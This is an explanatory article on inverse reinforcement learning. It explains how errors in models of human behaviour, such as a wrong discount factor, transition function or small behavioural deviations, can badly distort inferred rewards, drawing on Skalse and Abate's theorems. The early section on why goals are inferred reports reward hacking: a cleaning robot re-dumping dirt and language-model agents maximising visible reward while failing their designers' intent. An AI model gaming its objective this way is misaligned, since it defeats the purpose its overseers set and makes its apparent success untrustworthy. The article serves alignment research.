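# What the sensitivity of reward inference to wrong models of human behaviour means for value learning

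## Learning values from behaviour and the model of the person it requires

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The system infers its goal from evidence about people, most often their behaviour, instead of being given a goal that its designers wrote down. The usual technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses a record of behaviour to infer a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes and so represents what the agent wants. This inference requires an assumption about how wants produce behaviour, which researchers call the behavioural model. No such model fits people exactly, and theorems published since 2022 show that small errors in the model can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

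### Why infer a goal at all

Goals that people write down tend to go wrong when a capable system pursues them. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best strategy is to keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it often consists of an agent optimising its objective exactly as written when the wording doesn't match the designers' intent. The problem persists in language models. Çağatan (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a classic set of small test worlds into text and ran current language-model agents in them. With no training on the tasks, the agents collected high visible reward but did poorly on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Training them directly on the visible reward widened the gap between the two measures.

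For many tasks, nobody knows what reward function to write. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its older counterpart in economics, give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no obvious reward function. But people can do both, and a system can watch them. Behaviour is also plentiful. Joar Skalse, who proved many of the sensitivity theorems, argues in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that IRL can draw on far more data than methods that need people to rate a system's outputs.

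The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans list social media logs, videos and history books among the possible sources of data on human behaviour, but warn that these records do not come divided into situations and choices. If a pilot in a video hits an attacker by reflex, someone must decide whether the blow counts as an action that reveals the pilot's values, and that decision is already part of a behavioural model.

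### How the inference works

IRL borrows its picture of an agent from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each moment the world is in some state. The agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each state that may follow. For a car, the states are its possible positions and orientations, the actions are the signals to the steering and pedals, and the transition function describes how the car responds. The reward function gives each step a number, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of rewards that lie further off. A whole course of events is then worth

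R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where R₀ is the reward of the opening step, R₁ that of the next, and so on. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the policy, or a sample of the behaviour it produces, and looks for the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem for an agent whose behaviour is optimal. A behavioural model is a function that takes in a reward function and gives out a policy. The learning algorithm (the "learner") searches for a reward function that the model would turn into the observed behaviour. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2020), said in an interview that working out people's goals requires working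 out how they pursue them.

Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms rely on one of three behavioural models. The simplest is optimality, which assumes that the person always takes a best available action. This is rarely realistic, because people make mistakes and have limited information.

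Boltzmann rationality allows for error. Write Q(s, a) for the total discounted reward that a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. The model then gives the probability of each action as

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. Every action has some chance, and better actions have more. The number β fixes the amount of noise. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the behaviour approaches optimality.

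Maximum causal entropy builds the randomness into the goal. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. The person maximises reward plus a bonus at every step for entropy, which measures how spread out their choice of action is. Skalse and Abate motivate this with a choice between two train routes. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster but only if the traveller catches every connection. A perfect planner may take the faster route, while someone who knows that things go wrong may prefer the direct one. A Boltzmann-rational person, oddly, errs now but plans as though they will never err again. The maximum causal entropy formula looks like the Boltzmann formula, except that its Q accounts for the person being as erratic later as they are now.

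Suppose, for example, that a person spends each free afternoon either walking to a café or staying at home. Going is worth 2 to them, staying is worth 0, and β = 1. The two exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, so the person goes with probability 7.39/8.39, or about 88 per cent. A learner that sees the person go 88 per cent of the time and assumes β = 1 can invert the model by taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, and correctly infer that going is worth 2 more than staying.

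If the learner had assumed β = 2, it would have inferred 1 instead of 2. This error is harmless because halving every value doesn't change the order of the options. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point for maximum causal entropy behaviour over many steps, where a wrong noise level rescales the reward. Some other errors in the behavioural model are more harmful.

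### The café that had already closed

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who goes to a café without knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes people have full knowledge cannot explain the trip by a wish for a drink, because it assumes the person knew the café was closed. It infers some other preference, such as a wish to go for a walk.

The original example has no numbers, so we can use the ones above. Suppose the drink is worth 3 to this person and the walk, which they dislike, is worth −1, making a trip to an open café worth 2. They never check the opening hours and always believe the café is open, so they set out on 88 per cent of afternoons, whether it is open or not. The learner assumes the person is fully informed and expects only a walk when the café is closed. It therefore concludes from the closed afternoons that the walk alone is worth 2. The person also goes on 88 per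 cent of the open afternoons, so the learner concludes that the walk and drink together are worth 2, which means the drink is worth 0.

The learner infers that the person loves walking and does not care about coffee. This reward fits the data perfectly even though the value of the walk has the wrong sign, and more afternoons like this would make the learner more certain. An assistant acting on this reward would suggest scenic detours and never mention the opening hours.

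This is misspecification, a difference between the learner's model of behaviour and how the person really behaves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward stays well defined in such cases, but need not be the person's own. The mismatch can involve more than the person's knowledge. A learner that assumes people have an ability they lack may infer that they strongly prefer not to use it. A learner whose model leaves out forgetting may infer that somebody who resets their password every week likes resetting passwords.

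A learner can also fail with a correct model of the person. Suppose it knows that the person always believes the café is open. However many afternoons it observes, it can learn only that the walk and the drink together are worth 2. The drink could be worth 3 and the walk −1, both could be worth 1, or the drink could be worth −1 and the walk 3. The reward function is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not single it out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a better algorithm cannot help, because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour also lead to the same data.

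How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. The sum is enough to decide whether to suggest a trip to the café, but not whether to have coffee delivered. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, under each of the three standard models, the ambiguity does no harm while the system uses the reward in the environment where it learnt it, but they can't guarantee this for a new environment. Varying the environment can help. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. In the example, it would be enough to see what the person does once the café starts delivering. Misspecification is the worse problem, since it can leave a learner confident in a single answer, with no sign in the data that it is wrong.

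### Copying people and doing better than them

Whether a wrong reward matters also depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish two purposes, imitation and preference elicitation. Imitation aims to produce a system that behaves as the demonstrator does, so the inferred reward only has to reproduce that behaviour. Preference elicitation aims to find out what the person wants, so the reward itself has to be right.

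The gap between the two can be arbitrarily wide. Rawat and Rust point out that a learner can always define the reward as the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses each action. Under the maximum causal entropy model, this reward fits any behaviour perfectly. But it treats people as wanting to do whatever they usually do, which doesn't help anyone trying to serve them.

Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to the true reward even when the candidates are less contrived. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which this person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a few small mistakes about how the person plans would lower its score below 99, and a learner scored on its predictions would then choose the wrong reward.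 They concede that real behaviour offers finer clues, such as how someone studies for an exam, but doubt that these clues always suffice. In language modelling, for example, simple models that left out the underlying structure long predicted better than models designed to capture it.

The two purposes correspond roughly to two versions of value learning. Narrow value learning aims to infer what a person wants in a limited task, while the person can still correct the system. *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* gives the example of an assistant that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and does not want to inconvenience anybody. The assistant may fix errors that the user would recognise as errors, but it does not pursue wildly different aims on the user's behalf. Most work on IRL is narrow in this sense, and some of it is done at large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google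 Maps project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. Its model of drivers is surely wrong in places, but drivers can ignore a route they dislike.

Ambitious value learning aims to learn a reward function good enough to be safe when a very capable system maximises it. Rohin Shah, who defines the idea in *What is ambitious value learning?*, stresses that such a system should exceed human performance and make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. A system that only copies people cannot do this. Skalse gives the example of chess. A program trained on the games of strong players may come to play slightly better than they do by combining their best moves, but it needs something like a reward to maximise if it is to invent new strategies and play far better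 than they do.

To do better than people, a system must know which of their actions were mistakes. This is the central point of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. A perfectly accurate model of a person brings the system to perfect mimicry "and no farther", even though greater accuracy usually makes a model better. To improve on the person, the system needs an account of where they go wrong, which determines which parts of their behaviour it should keep and which it should discard. Christiano thinks the problem would remain far from solved even for a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do in every circumstance.

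The café example, on a day when the café is open, shows why such a table would not settle the question. The person stays at home on 12 per cent of afternoons, although going is worth more to them. Under Boltzmann rationality, those afternoons are mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula from a person who makes no mistakes but has reasons the observer cannot see, such as a headache. The two accounts predict exactly the same behaviour for a single choice like this one, but a helpful system should encourage the person to go out under the first account and leave them alone under the second.

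Steinhardt and Evans simulate a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. One learner assumes that she acts optimally apart from some unknown amount of noise. After observing her put the work off for six days, it is very confident that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally writes it, the learner attributes her behaviour to noise, and its estimate of how much she values the paper returns roughly to where it began. Another learner allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overweight whatever is immediate, which leads people to put off what they had planned to do. This learner never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the paper. For most of the nine days, an assistant built on the first learner's model would have helped Alice abandon a paper she wanted to finish.

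Simple models of human error work well enough in narrow domains. Christiano expects them to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn the error model from behaviour along with the reward, which would otherwise be the obvious remedy.

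Nobody expects a perfect behavioural model, so the prospects of value learning depend on how errors in the model affect the inferred reward. If the error in the reward is proportional to the error in the model, a roughly right model gives a roughly right reward, and advances in psychology bring the system closer to what people want. If it is not, Skalse writes, "we should probably give up on IRL". Skalse and Abate prove that even a mild error about a person's discount factor, or about the transition function, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Does that defeat the strategy of learning values from behaviour, or does it only limit what a system can safely do with the reward it infers?

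## What the sensitivity theorems prove

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that if a learner's behavioural model has any error in the discount factor or the transition function, however small, the learner is no longer guaranteed to infer a reward function with exactly the right optimal policies. They presumed at the time that a nearly right discount factor would still lead to a nearly right reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that it need not. The statements below follow their longer paper from the same year, which combines the two sets of results and corrects one of the formulas.

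### When a model tolerates an error

The theorems concern an idealised learner with unlimited data, in a world with finitely many states and actions. A person has a true reward function R\* and acts on it by some rule g, so the learner observes the policy g(R\*). The learner assumes a different rule f and looks for a reward function R_H that would produce the same policy under f, so that f(R_H) = g(R\*). Because the data are unlimited, any error in R_H comes from the behavioural model or from the fact that several reward functions can fit the policy equally well.

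Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model f "ε-robust to misspecification with g" when a learner that assumes f, watching a person who follows g, always infers a reward within a distance ε of the true one. In symbols, d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε for all rewards R₁ and R₂ such that f(R₁) = g(R₂), where R₂ is the person's reward and R₁ is any reward the learner might infer from their behaviour.

The definition has three further conditions. One is that f can produce every policy that g can produce. Without this condition, a learner might observe behaviour that its model cannot explain. For example, if a learner assumes that people never act at random and then observes someone who does, the reward it infers depends on the details of its algorithm, but the theorems are meant to hold for any algorithm.

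Another condition requires the learner to do well when its model is right, so if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) must again be at most ε. This excludes learners with a wrong model that succeed only by luck. Suppose that two very different rewards lead to the same policy under f, so the learner can't tell them apart. If people who follow g happen never to show that policy, the learner never has to choose between the two rewards and never goes wrong. Skalse and Abate don't want to count this as robustness, because g would have to avoid exactly those policies that f assigns to very different rewards. The last condition is that f and g differ, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

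The first paper uses a yes-or-no test instead of a distance. An inferred reward counts as right if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, on a stricter criterion, if it ranks all policies in the same order. Neither test can distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a badly wrong one, so the later papers use a distance between rewards.

### Measuring the difference between two rewards

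The obvious measure is Euclidean distance, which treats each reward function as a list of numbers and takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan use it in their own sensitivity theorems. But the distance can be large when two reward functions rank policies the same way, and small when they rank them in opposite ways. Multiplying every reward by a million doesn't change the ranking of policies, but the new reward function is very far from the original. If R is any reward function under which some policies are better than others, 0.001R and −0.001R are very close together, even though the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

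A better measure should be unaffected by any change to the reward that preserves the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate proved that every such change is one of three kinds or a combination of them. The simplest kind is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

Potential shaping attaches a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. In effect the person receives an advance on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole course of events, the additions come to

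(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each advance cancels against its repayment. The total depends only on where the person started, so no policy gains on any other. The cancellation works only if the γ in the shaping is the same as the γ in the discounting.

The remaining change, called S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 3 and −1 for the two outcomes give the same expected total as rewards of 1 and 1. Whether a change keeps the average the same depends on the outcome probabilities, and therefore on the transition function.

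The STARC distance (short for "standardised reward comparison") compares two rewards after removing all three kinds of change. Skalse and Abate first replace each reward with the one of smallest Euclidean length among those that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution. They then divide each replacement by its length, so that it has length 1. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

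Two vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. The STARC distance is half the distance between the standardised rewards, so it equals sin(θ/2). It is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The paper loosely describes rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, but a right angle gives a distance of about 0.71.

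For example, suppose someone chooses every afternoon between a café, a park and staying at home, and nothing else changes from day to day. One person likes only the café and values the three options at 2, 0 and 0. Another likes the café and the park equally and values the options at 2, 2 and 0. In this small world, standardising means subtracting the average and dividing by the length of the result. Subtracting the average gives (4/3, −2/3, −2/3) and (2/3, 2/3, −4/3), which are exactly 60 degrees apart. These two people, who agree that the café is at least as good as anything else, are 0.5 apart. A third person, who prefers the park to home and puts the café exactly halfway between them, is 0.71 from the first.

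Any reward function that favours some policies over others is also at a distance of 0.5 from one under which all policies are equally good.

The theorems use this measure because it bounds, from above and below, the worst loss that can follow from optimising one reward in place of another. Any other distance with this property provably agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC, an older and widely used measure, lacks the property. Two rewards that differ only by redistribution can be almost as far apart as EPIC allows, even though they produce the same behaviour under every standard behavioural model.

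### What each standard model tolerates

The assumption that people act optimally tolerates no error. A learner that sees every best action in every state has exactly enough information to recover the optimal policies. If the person's rule differs at all from the assumed one, then for some reward they will show a different set of actions, and the learner will infer a reward with different optimal policies. Skalse and Abate also prove that, outside the trivial case of one state and two actions, a learner cannot recover the full ranking of policies from optimal behaviour, even if its model is correct. So there is some positive level of accuracy, as measured by STARC, that this model cannot guarantee, whatever rule the person follows.

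A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate more error in its model of the person than one that assumes optimality, though how much depends on what it needs to learn. If it needs only the right optimal policies, the person may follow any rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen and makes the best actions the most likely. This class of rules is large, which is a good reason to prefer the Boltzmann model to optimality. But it excludes maximum causal entropy, the other standard model with noise. In the example of the two train routes, people who follow that model may usually take the direct train even where a perfect planner would not, and the learner would wrongly conclude that a perfect planner would take it too.

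If the learner needs the whole ranking of policies, a Boltzmann-rational model of the person can safely be wrong only about the noise parameter β. The true β may even vary with the reward, so that people are more careful when they want some things than when they want others. A maximum causal entropy model can likewise safely be wrong only about the weight on the entropy bonus. Assuming either model when the person follows the other can produce a wrong ranking.

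The noise parameter β is an exception because, as in the café example, a wrong β changes only the overall size of the inferred reward, which doesn't affect the ranking. Skalse and Abate argue that the same is probably true of other models. If behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, it must depend on the reward's size somewhere. Otherwise, shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the behaviour unchanged, and every reward would produce the same behaviour as no reward.

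When a distance replaces the yes-or-no test, the condition for the two noisy models is exact but less intuitive. A model f tolerates g to within ε if and only if people who follow g behave as though they first altered their reward by a STARC distance of at most ε and then followed f. For ε below 0.5, the alteration may combine any of the three harmless changes with a further change whose Euclidean size is at most sin(2 arcsin ε) times the length of the reward after removing shaping and redistribution. This formula is the long paper's correction of an earlier version. At ε = 0.1, it allows a further change of about 20 per cent of that length, twice what the earlier version allowed.

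This result describes every tolerable error, but it doesn't show whether a particular mistake is tolerable. Skalse and Abate therefore examined three mistakes that any real learner is likely to make.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Economists' estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, and designers of reinforcement learning systems tend to choose the discount factor γ somewhat arbitrarily, so the chosen value is almost certainly wrong. To explain why this matters, Skalse and Abate use a world with three states, in which an agent can go from the first state to the last either directly or through the third.

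Suppose Maya and Tom each leave work every evening and either go straight home or go to the gym first. Both discount at 0.99 per step and value the direct trip home at 1, but they differ in how they value the two steps of the gym route.

| | Going to the gym | Going home from the gym | Gym route at γ = 0.99 | Gym route at γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| Tom | −99 | 102 | 1.98 | 0.96 |

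Maya doesn't mind the gym and enjoys the trip home afterwards, while Tom hates going and feels enormous relief when it is over. At a discount factor of 0.99, the gym route is worth 1.98 to each of them, which is 0.98 more than going straight home. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, each goes to the gym on about 73 per cent of evenings, so an observer could not work out from their choices which of them hates the gym, however many evenings were observed.

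Now suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98. From the 73 per cent, it infers a reward for both people on which the gym route is better by 0.98. This is nearly right for Maya, whose gym route is better by 0.96 at this discount factor. For Tom the sign is wrong, because at this discount factor his relief counts for a little less and going straight home is slightly better under his own reward function. A system that plans with the inferred reward and the same discount factor would therefore send him to the gym.

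The general argument replaces the gym with an arbitrary shaping term. Take any reward function R and any potential Φ, and consider

R + k(0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

for some number k. At a discount factor of 0.99 this is R plus potential shaping, so it leads to the same behaviour as R. To judge it at 0.98, split the added term in two:

k(0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) = k(0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) + 0.01kΦ(s′)

The first part on the right is potential shaping at 0.98, which changes nothing, but the remainder, 0.01kΦ(s′), changes what the person wants. When k = 100 the remainder equals Φ(s′), and when k = 10,000 it is a hundred times as large and may outweigh R. Tom's reward is Maya's with k = 100 and Φ equal to −1 at the gym and 0 elsewhere. The remainder is therefore a penalty of 1 for going to the gym, which accounts for the drop from 1.96 to 0.96.

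A smaller error in the discount factor can still produce the same distortion, but only with a larger k. If the learner assumes 0.989 instead of 0.98, the remainder is 0.001kΦ(s′), which reaches the size of Φ(s′) only at k = 1,000. Tom would need to feel −990 about going to the gym and 1,002 about going home from it. The theorem covers arbitrarily small errors because it places no limit on k. With a fixed limit on k and on Φ, the remainder would shrink in proportion to the error.

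A large k does not always require such strong feelings, however, because small daily rewards are enough over long horizons. Suppose that a promotion brings someone a pleasure of 1 at once and a burden of 0.01 on that day and every day after. At a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the burden adds up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so the promotion is worth exactly nothing to them and they are as likely to decline it as to accept. At 0.98, the burden adds up to only 0.5, and the promotion looks clearly worth having. If we reverse the signs, so that the promotion is unpleasant at first and slightly rewarding ever after, it looks clearly worth avoiding at 0.98. Yet at 0.99, both rewards produce the same behaviour as complete indifference to promotion. The example is potential shaping with k = 100 and a Φ that rises by only 0.01 with the promotion.

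Skalse and Abate prove that a behavioural model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's. The result applies to any model that gives the same policy for rewards that differ only by potential shaping at the model's own discount factor. All three standard models do this, and Skalse and Abate expect the same of nearly any model with ordinary exponential discounting. The only requirement on the environment is that the person's choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state.

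The figure of 0.5 comes from comparing two rewards, one with k very large and positive and the other with k very large and negative. They produce the same behaviour at 0.99 but rank policies in almost opposite orders at 0.98, so the STARC distance between them is close to 1. A learner cannot tell from the behaviour which reward produced it, and no single answer can be closer than about 0.5 to both. Complete indifference is exactly 0.5 from every other reward, so a learner could match this worst case by ignoring the behaviour and reporting that the person doesn't care about anything.

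A preference for simple rewards would not help a Boltzmann learner here, because all the rewards that explain the behaviour equally well at the learner's discount factor, 0.98, also rank policies identically at 0.98. The theorem also holds if we judge the result at the person's own discount factor, 0.99, but the error then arises differently. Rewards that explain the behaviour equally well at 0.98 can rank policies in conflicting ways at 0.99, and the definition of robustness counts the worst of them. The result then depends on which of these rewards the learner chooses.

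### A slightly wrong picture of the environment

A similar argument applies to the transition function, with redistribution in place of potential shaping. Suppose a bus arrives on time with probability 0.9. One passenger doesn't care about lateness and values the ride at 1 either way. Another values an on-time ride at 21 and a late one at −179. The ride's average value to the second passenger is 0.9 × 21 − 0.1 × 179 = 1, the same as to the first, so they take the bus equally often. A learner that puts the probability of an on-time arrival at 0.89 infers the same thing about both passengers, because they behave identically. But at that probability the ride would be worth 0.89 × 21 − 0.11 × 179 = −1 on average to the second passenger and still 1 to the first.

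As with the discount factor, a smaller error in the probability requires a larger gap between the two outcomes, but some gap is large enough for any error. Skalse and Abate prove that a model which gives the same policy for all redistributed rewards is not ε-robust, for any ε below 0.5, to any error in the transition function, even one that affects only a single action in a single state. The result again covers all three standard models and any other rule that depends on the reward only through the expected value of each action.

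Skalse and Abate also give an example with a larger error. An agent moves around a grid whose opposite edges join, so that leaving at the top brings it back at the bottom. The ground is slippery, so an attempt to move right, for example, is equally likely to take the agent right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for any move with a rightward part and −1 for any move with a leftward part. A second gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On slippery ground, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, while trying to go left earns −1 and trying to go up or down earns 0. The two reward functions therefore lead to the same behaviour. On firm ground, where the agent moves exactly as it intends, going right earns the most under the first reward function,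 but going left earns the most under the second.

A learner can make this kind of error even if it knows how the world works, because explaining a person's behaviour requires the transition function that the person plans with. If they think the bus is more reliable than it is, a learner that uses the bus's true reliability has the wrong transition function for explaining what they do. The closed café is a larger error of the same kind.

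### Slightly different behaviour

The third result concerns small prediction errors of any origin. For every reward, the person's real policy must be within some small distance δ of the one the assumed model predicts. This covers any quirk that the model leaves out, provided that its effect on behaviour is small. The result also bears on the error from estimating a policy from a limited sample.

Skalse and Abate first prove that a model is robust to all such errors exactly when rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. The reason is that if two very different rewards lead to policies within δ of each other, a person could act as the model predicts for the second reward when they have the first, and follow the model otherwise. Their behaviour is never more than δ from the prediction, but when they have the first reward, the learner will infer a very wrong one.

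They then prove that no continuous model meets this requirement. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward, by Euclidean distance, makes only a small change in behaviour. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous. Any reward that makes some policies better than others can be scaled down until it is almost zero. The scaled reward and its negative are then close in Euclidean distance, so a continuous model predicts nearly the same behaviour for both. But they rank policies in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1.

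Suppose going to the café is worth 0.01 more to someone than staying at home. With β = 1, they go on 50.25 per cent of afternoons. If going were worth 0.01 less, they would go on 49.75 per cent. So if habit keeps them at home half a percentage point more often than the model predicts, the learner will wrongly infer that they prefer staying at home.

The person in the example hardly cares either way, so neither mistake loses them much reward in absolute terms. STARC doesn't reflect this because it divides out the size of the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that we can't exclude such cases by considering only rewards above a certain size, or by scaling all rewards to the same size, because a reward can be large without giving anyone a reason to choose one option over another. Adding 100 to the value of every option on every afternoon makes the reward large but leaves the difference between the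 café and home at 0.01. The proof adds a large term like this, worth the same under every policy, to both the tiny reward and its negative. Excluding the pairs used in the proof would require assuming a minimum size for what remains after standardisation removes such terms. This amounts to assuming that the person has a reasonably strong preference about something.

### What kind of claim these are

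All three negative results show that a guarantee fails. The definition of robustness requires the inferred reward to be close to the true one in every case, so a single pair of rewards that violates it proves that a model is not robust. The theorems show that such pairs exist, but not that most pairs violate the definition, or that a learner which is slightly wrong about the discount factor will usually infer a very wrong reward. How often such pairs arise in practice is an empirical question.

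However, the bad pairs are easier to exclude in some results than in others. The perturbation proof needs people who are close to indifferent, and an assumption about what people want could exclude them. With a wrong discount factor or transition function, every true reward has a bad partner. For any R, adding shaping with a large positive or a large negative k produces rewards that lead to the same behaviour as R at the person's discount factor, and at least one of them is far from R at the learner's. So knowing that the person's reward is an ordinary one helps only if the learner also has grounds to exclude the partner.

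This suggests restricting both the true reward and the inferred one to a smaller class. Skalse and Abate note that if rewards depend only on the state and the action, and never on the outcome, then no two of them differ by redistribution alone, and the theorem about the transition function no longer applies. If each reward function rewards only a single transition, no two differ by potential shaping, and the theorem about the discount factor no longer applies either. But the person's real reward must belong to the class. The first class excludes the reward of the passenger who minds being late, because it depends on the outcome, and the second excludes most people's rewards, because few people care about only one transition.

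Even where a restriction removes these counterexamples, it does not make the model robust. Within any smaller class, a Boltzmann-rational learner gets the whole ranking exactly right only if its error changes behaviour in the same way as a change in the noise parameter would. The restriction leaves open whether the learner can get the ranking approximately right.

The same framework can also give probabilistic guarantees. Suppose that a set of rewards contains the person's true reward with 95 per cent probability, and that the learner chooses from this set whenever something in it fits the behaviour. If the model is ε-robust within the set, the inferred reward is within ε of the true reward with at least 95 per cent probability. Skalse and Abate suggest low-complexity rewards as a candidate set, but they do not prove that the standard models are robust within it.

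## The case that the theorems undermine ambitious value learning

Some researchers think that nobody should try to infer, from behaviour, a reward function for a very capable system to maximise. Most of their case is older than the sensitivity theorems. Rohin Shah assembled it in a 2018 series of essays on value learning, and the theorems later supplied proofs for a step that had rested on examples. In outline, the argument runs:

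1. To do better than people, a system needs a model of the mistakes they make.
2. The system cannot learn that model from behaviour alone.
3. Any model that researchers supply instead will be somewhat wrong.
4. A small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward.
5. So nobody can guarantee that the inferred reward is safe to maximise, and a guarantee matters most when the system that maximises it is very capable.

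The case starts from Christiano's point that even a perfect model of a person only lets a system mimic them. Shah argues in the 2018 essay *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that if we settled for mimicry, economic incentives would probably lead people to use unsafe techniques that do exceed human performance.

### Every reward fits the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal people's mistakes, even if the learner is given perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state. The learner has to split the person's policy, π, into a reward function R and a "planner" p, which is the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Any pair for which p(R) = π explains the behaviour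 perfectly.

Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. So unless the learner assumes something about the planner, the behaviour rules out no reward function. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help here, although it did when the learner knew how the café-goer made decisions, because a planner that ignores the reward can also produce the policy that covers all of those environments.

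This ignorance can lead the system to choose a bad policy for the person. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy. If the person's reward function is R, the regret is the gap between the system's policy and the one R ranks best. If it is −R, the best policy is the one R ranks worst, so the regret is the gap between the system's policy and that one. The two gaps add up to the whole distance from R's worst policy to its best, so at least one of them is half that distance or more. Whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on faulty reward signals.

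Most planners that would explain a person's behaviour are absurd, but one of them is close to the sensible account. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as if its sign were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If we give this planner the reward −R, the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

If p is rational, −p is anti-rational and always chooses the worst option by its own reward function. The café example shows a noisy version of this. The person who values going 2 more than staying at home sets out on 88 per cent of afternoons. So does someone who values it 2 less, if they favour worse options exactly as strongly as the first person favours better ones. The first person would like more trips to the café, while the second would like none.

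Opposite motives can lead to the same action in ordinary life, even though nobody is anti-rational about everything. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and think her hand will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confident play that his hand is better. Within that one hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. We would normally find out which is right by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but we would still be assuming that she tends to do what gets her what she wants.

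### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, the usual practice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Adding two minus signs to a program for (p, R) gives a program for (−p, −R), so the two pairs are almost equally simple. A learner that prefers simple explanations therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

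Other pairs are probably simpler than the true one. A short instruction (apply the planner to the reward) turns any pair that fits into the person's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Some trivial pairs come close to this minimum. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.

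The true pair is likely to be longer because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of each such effect and classify it as a bias or a preference. People disagree about this classification both within and between cultures.

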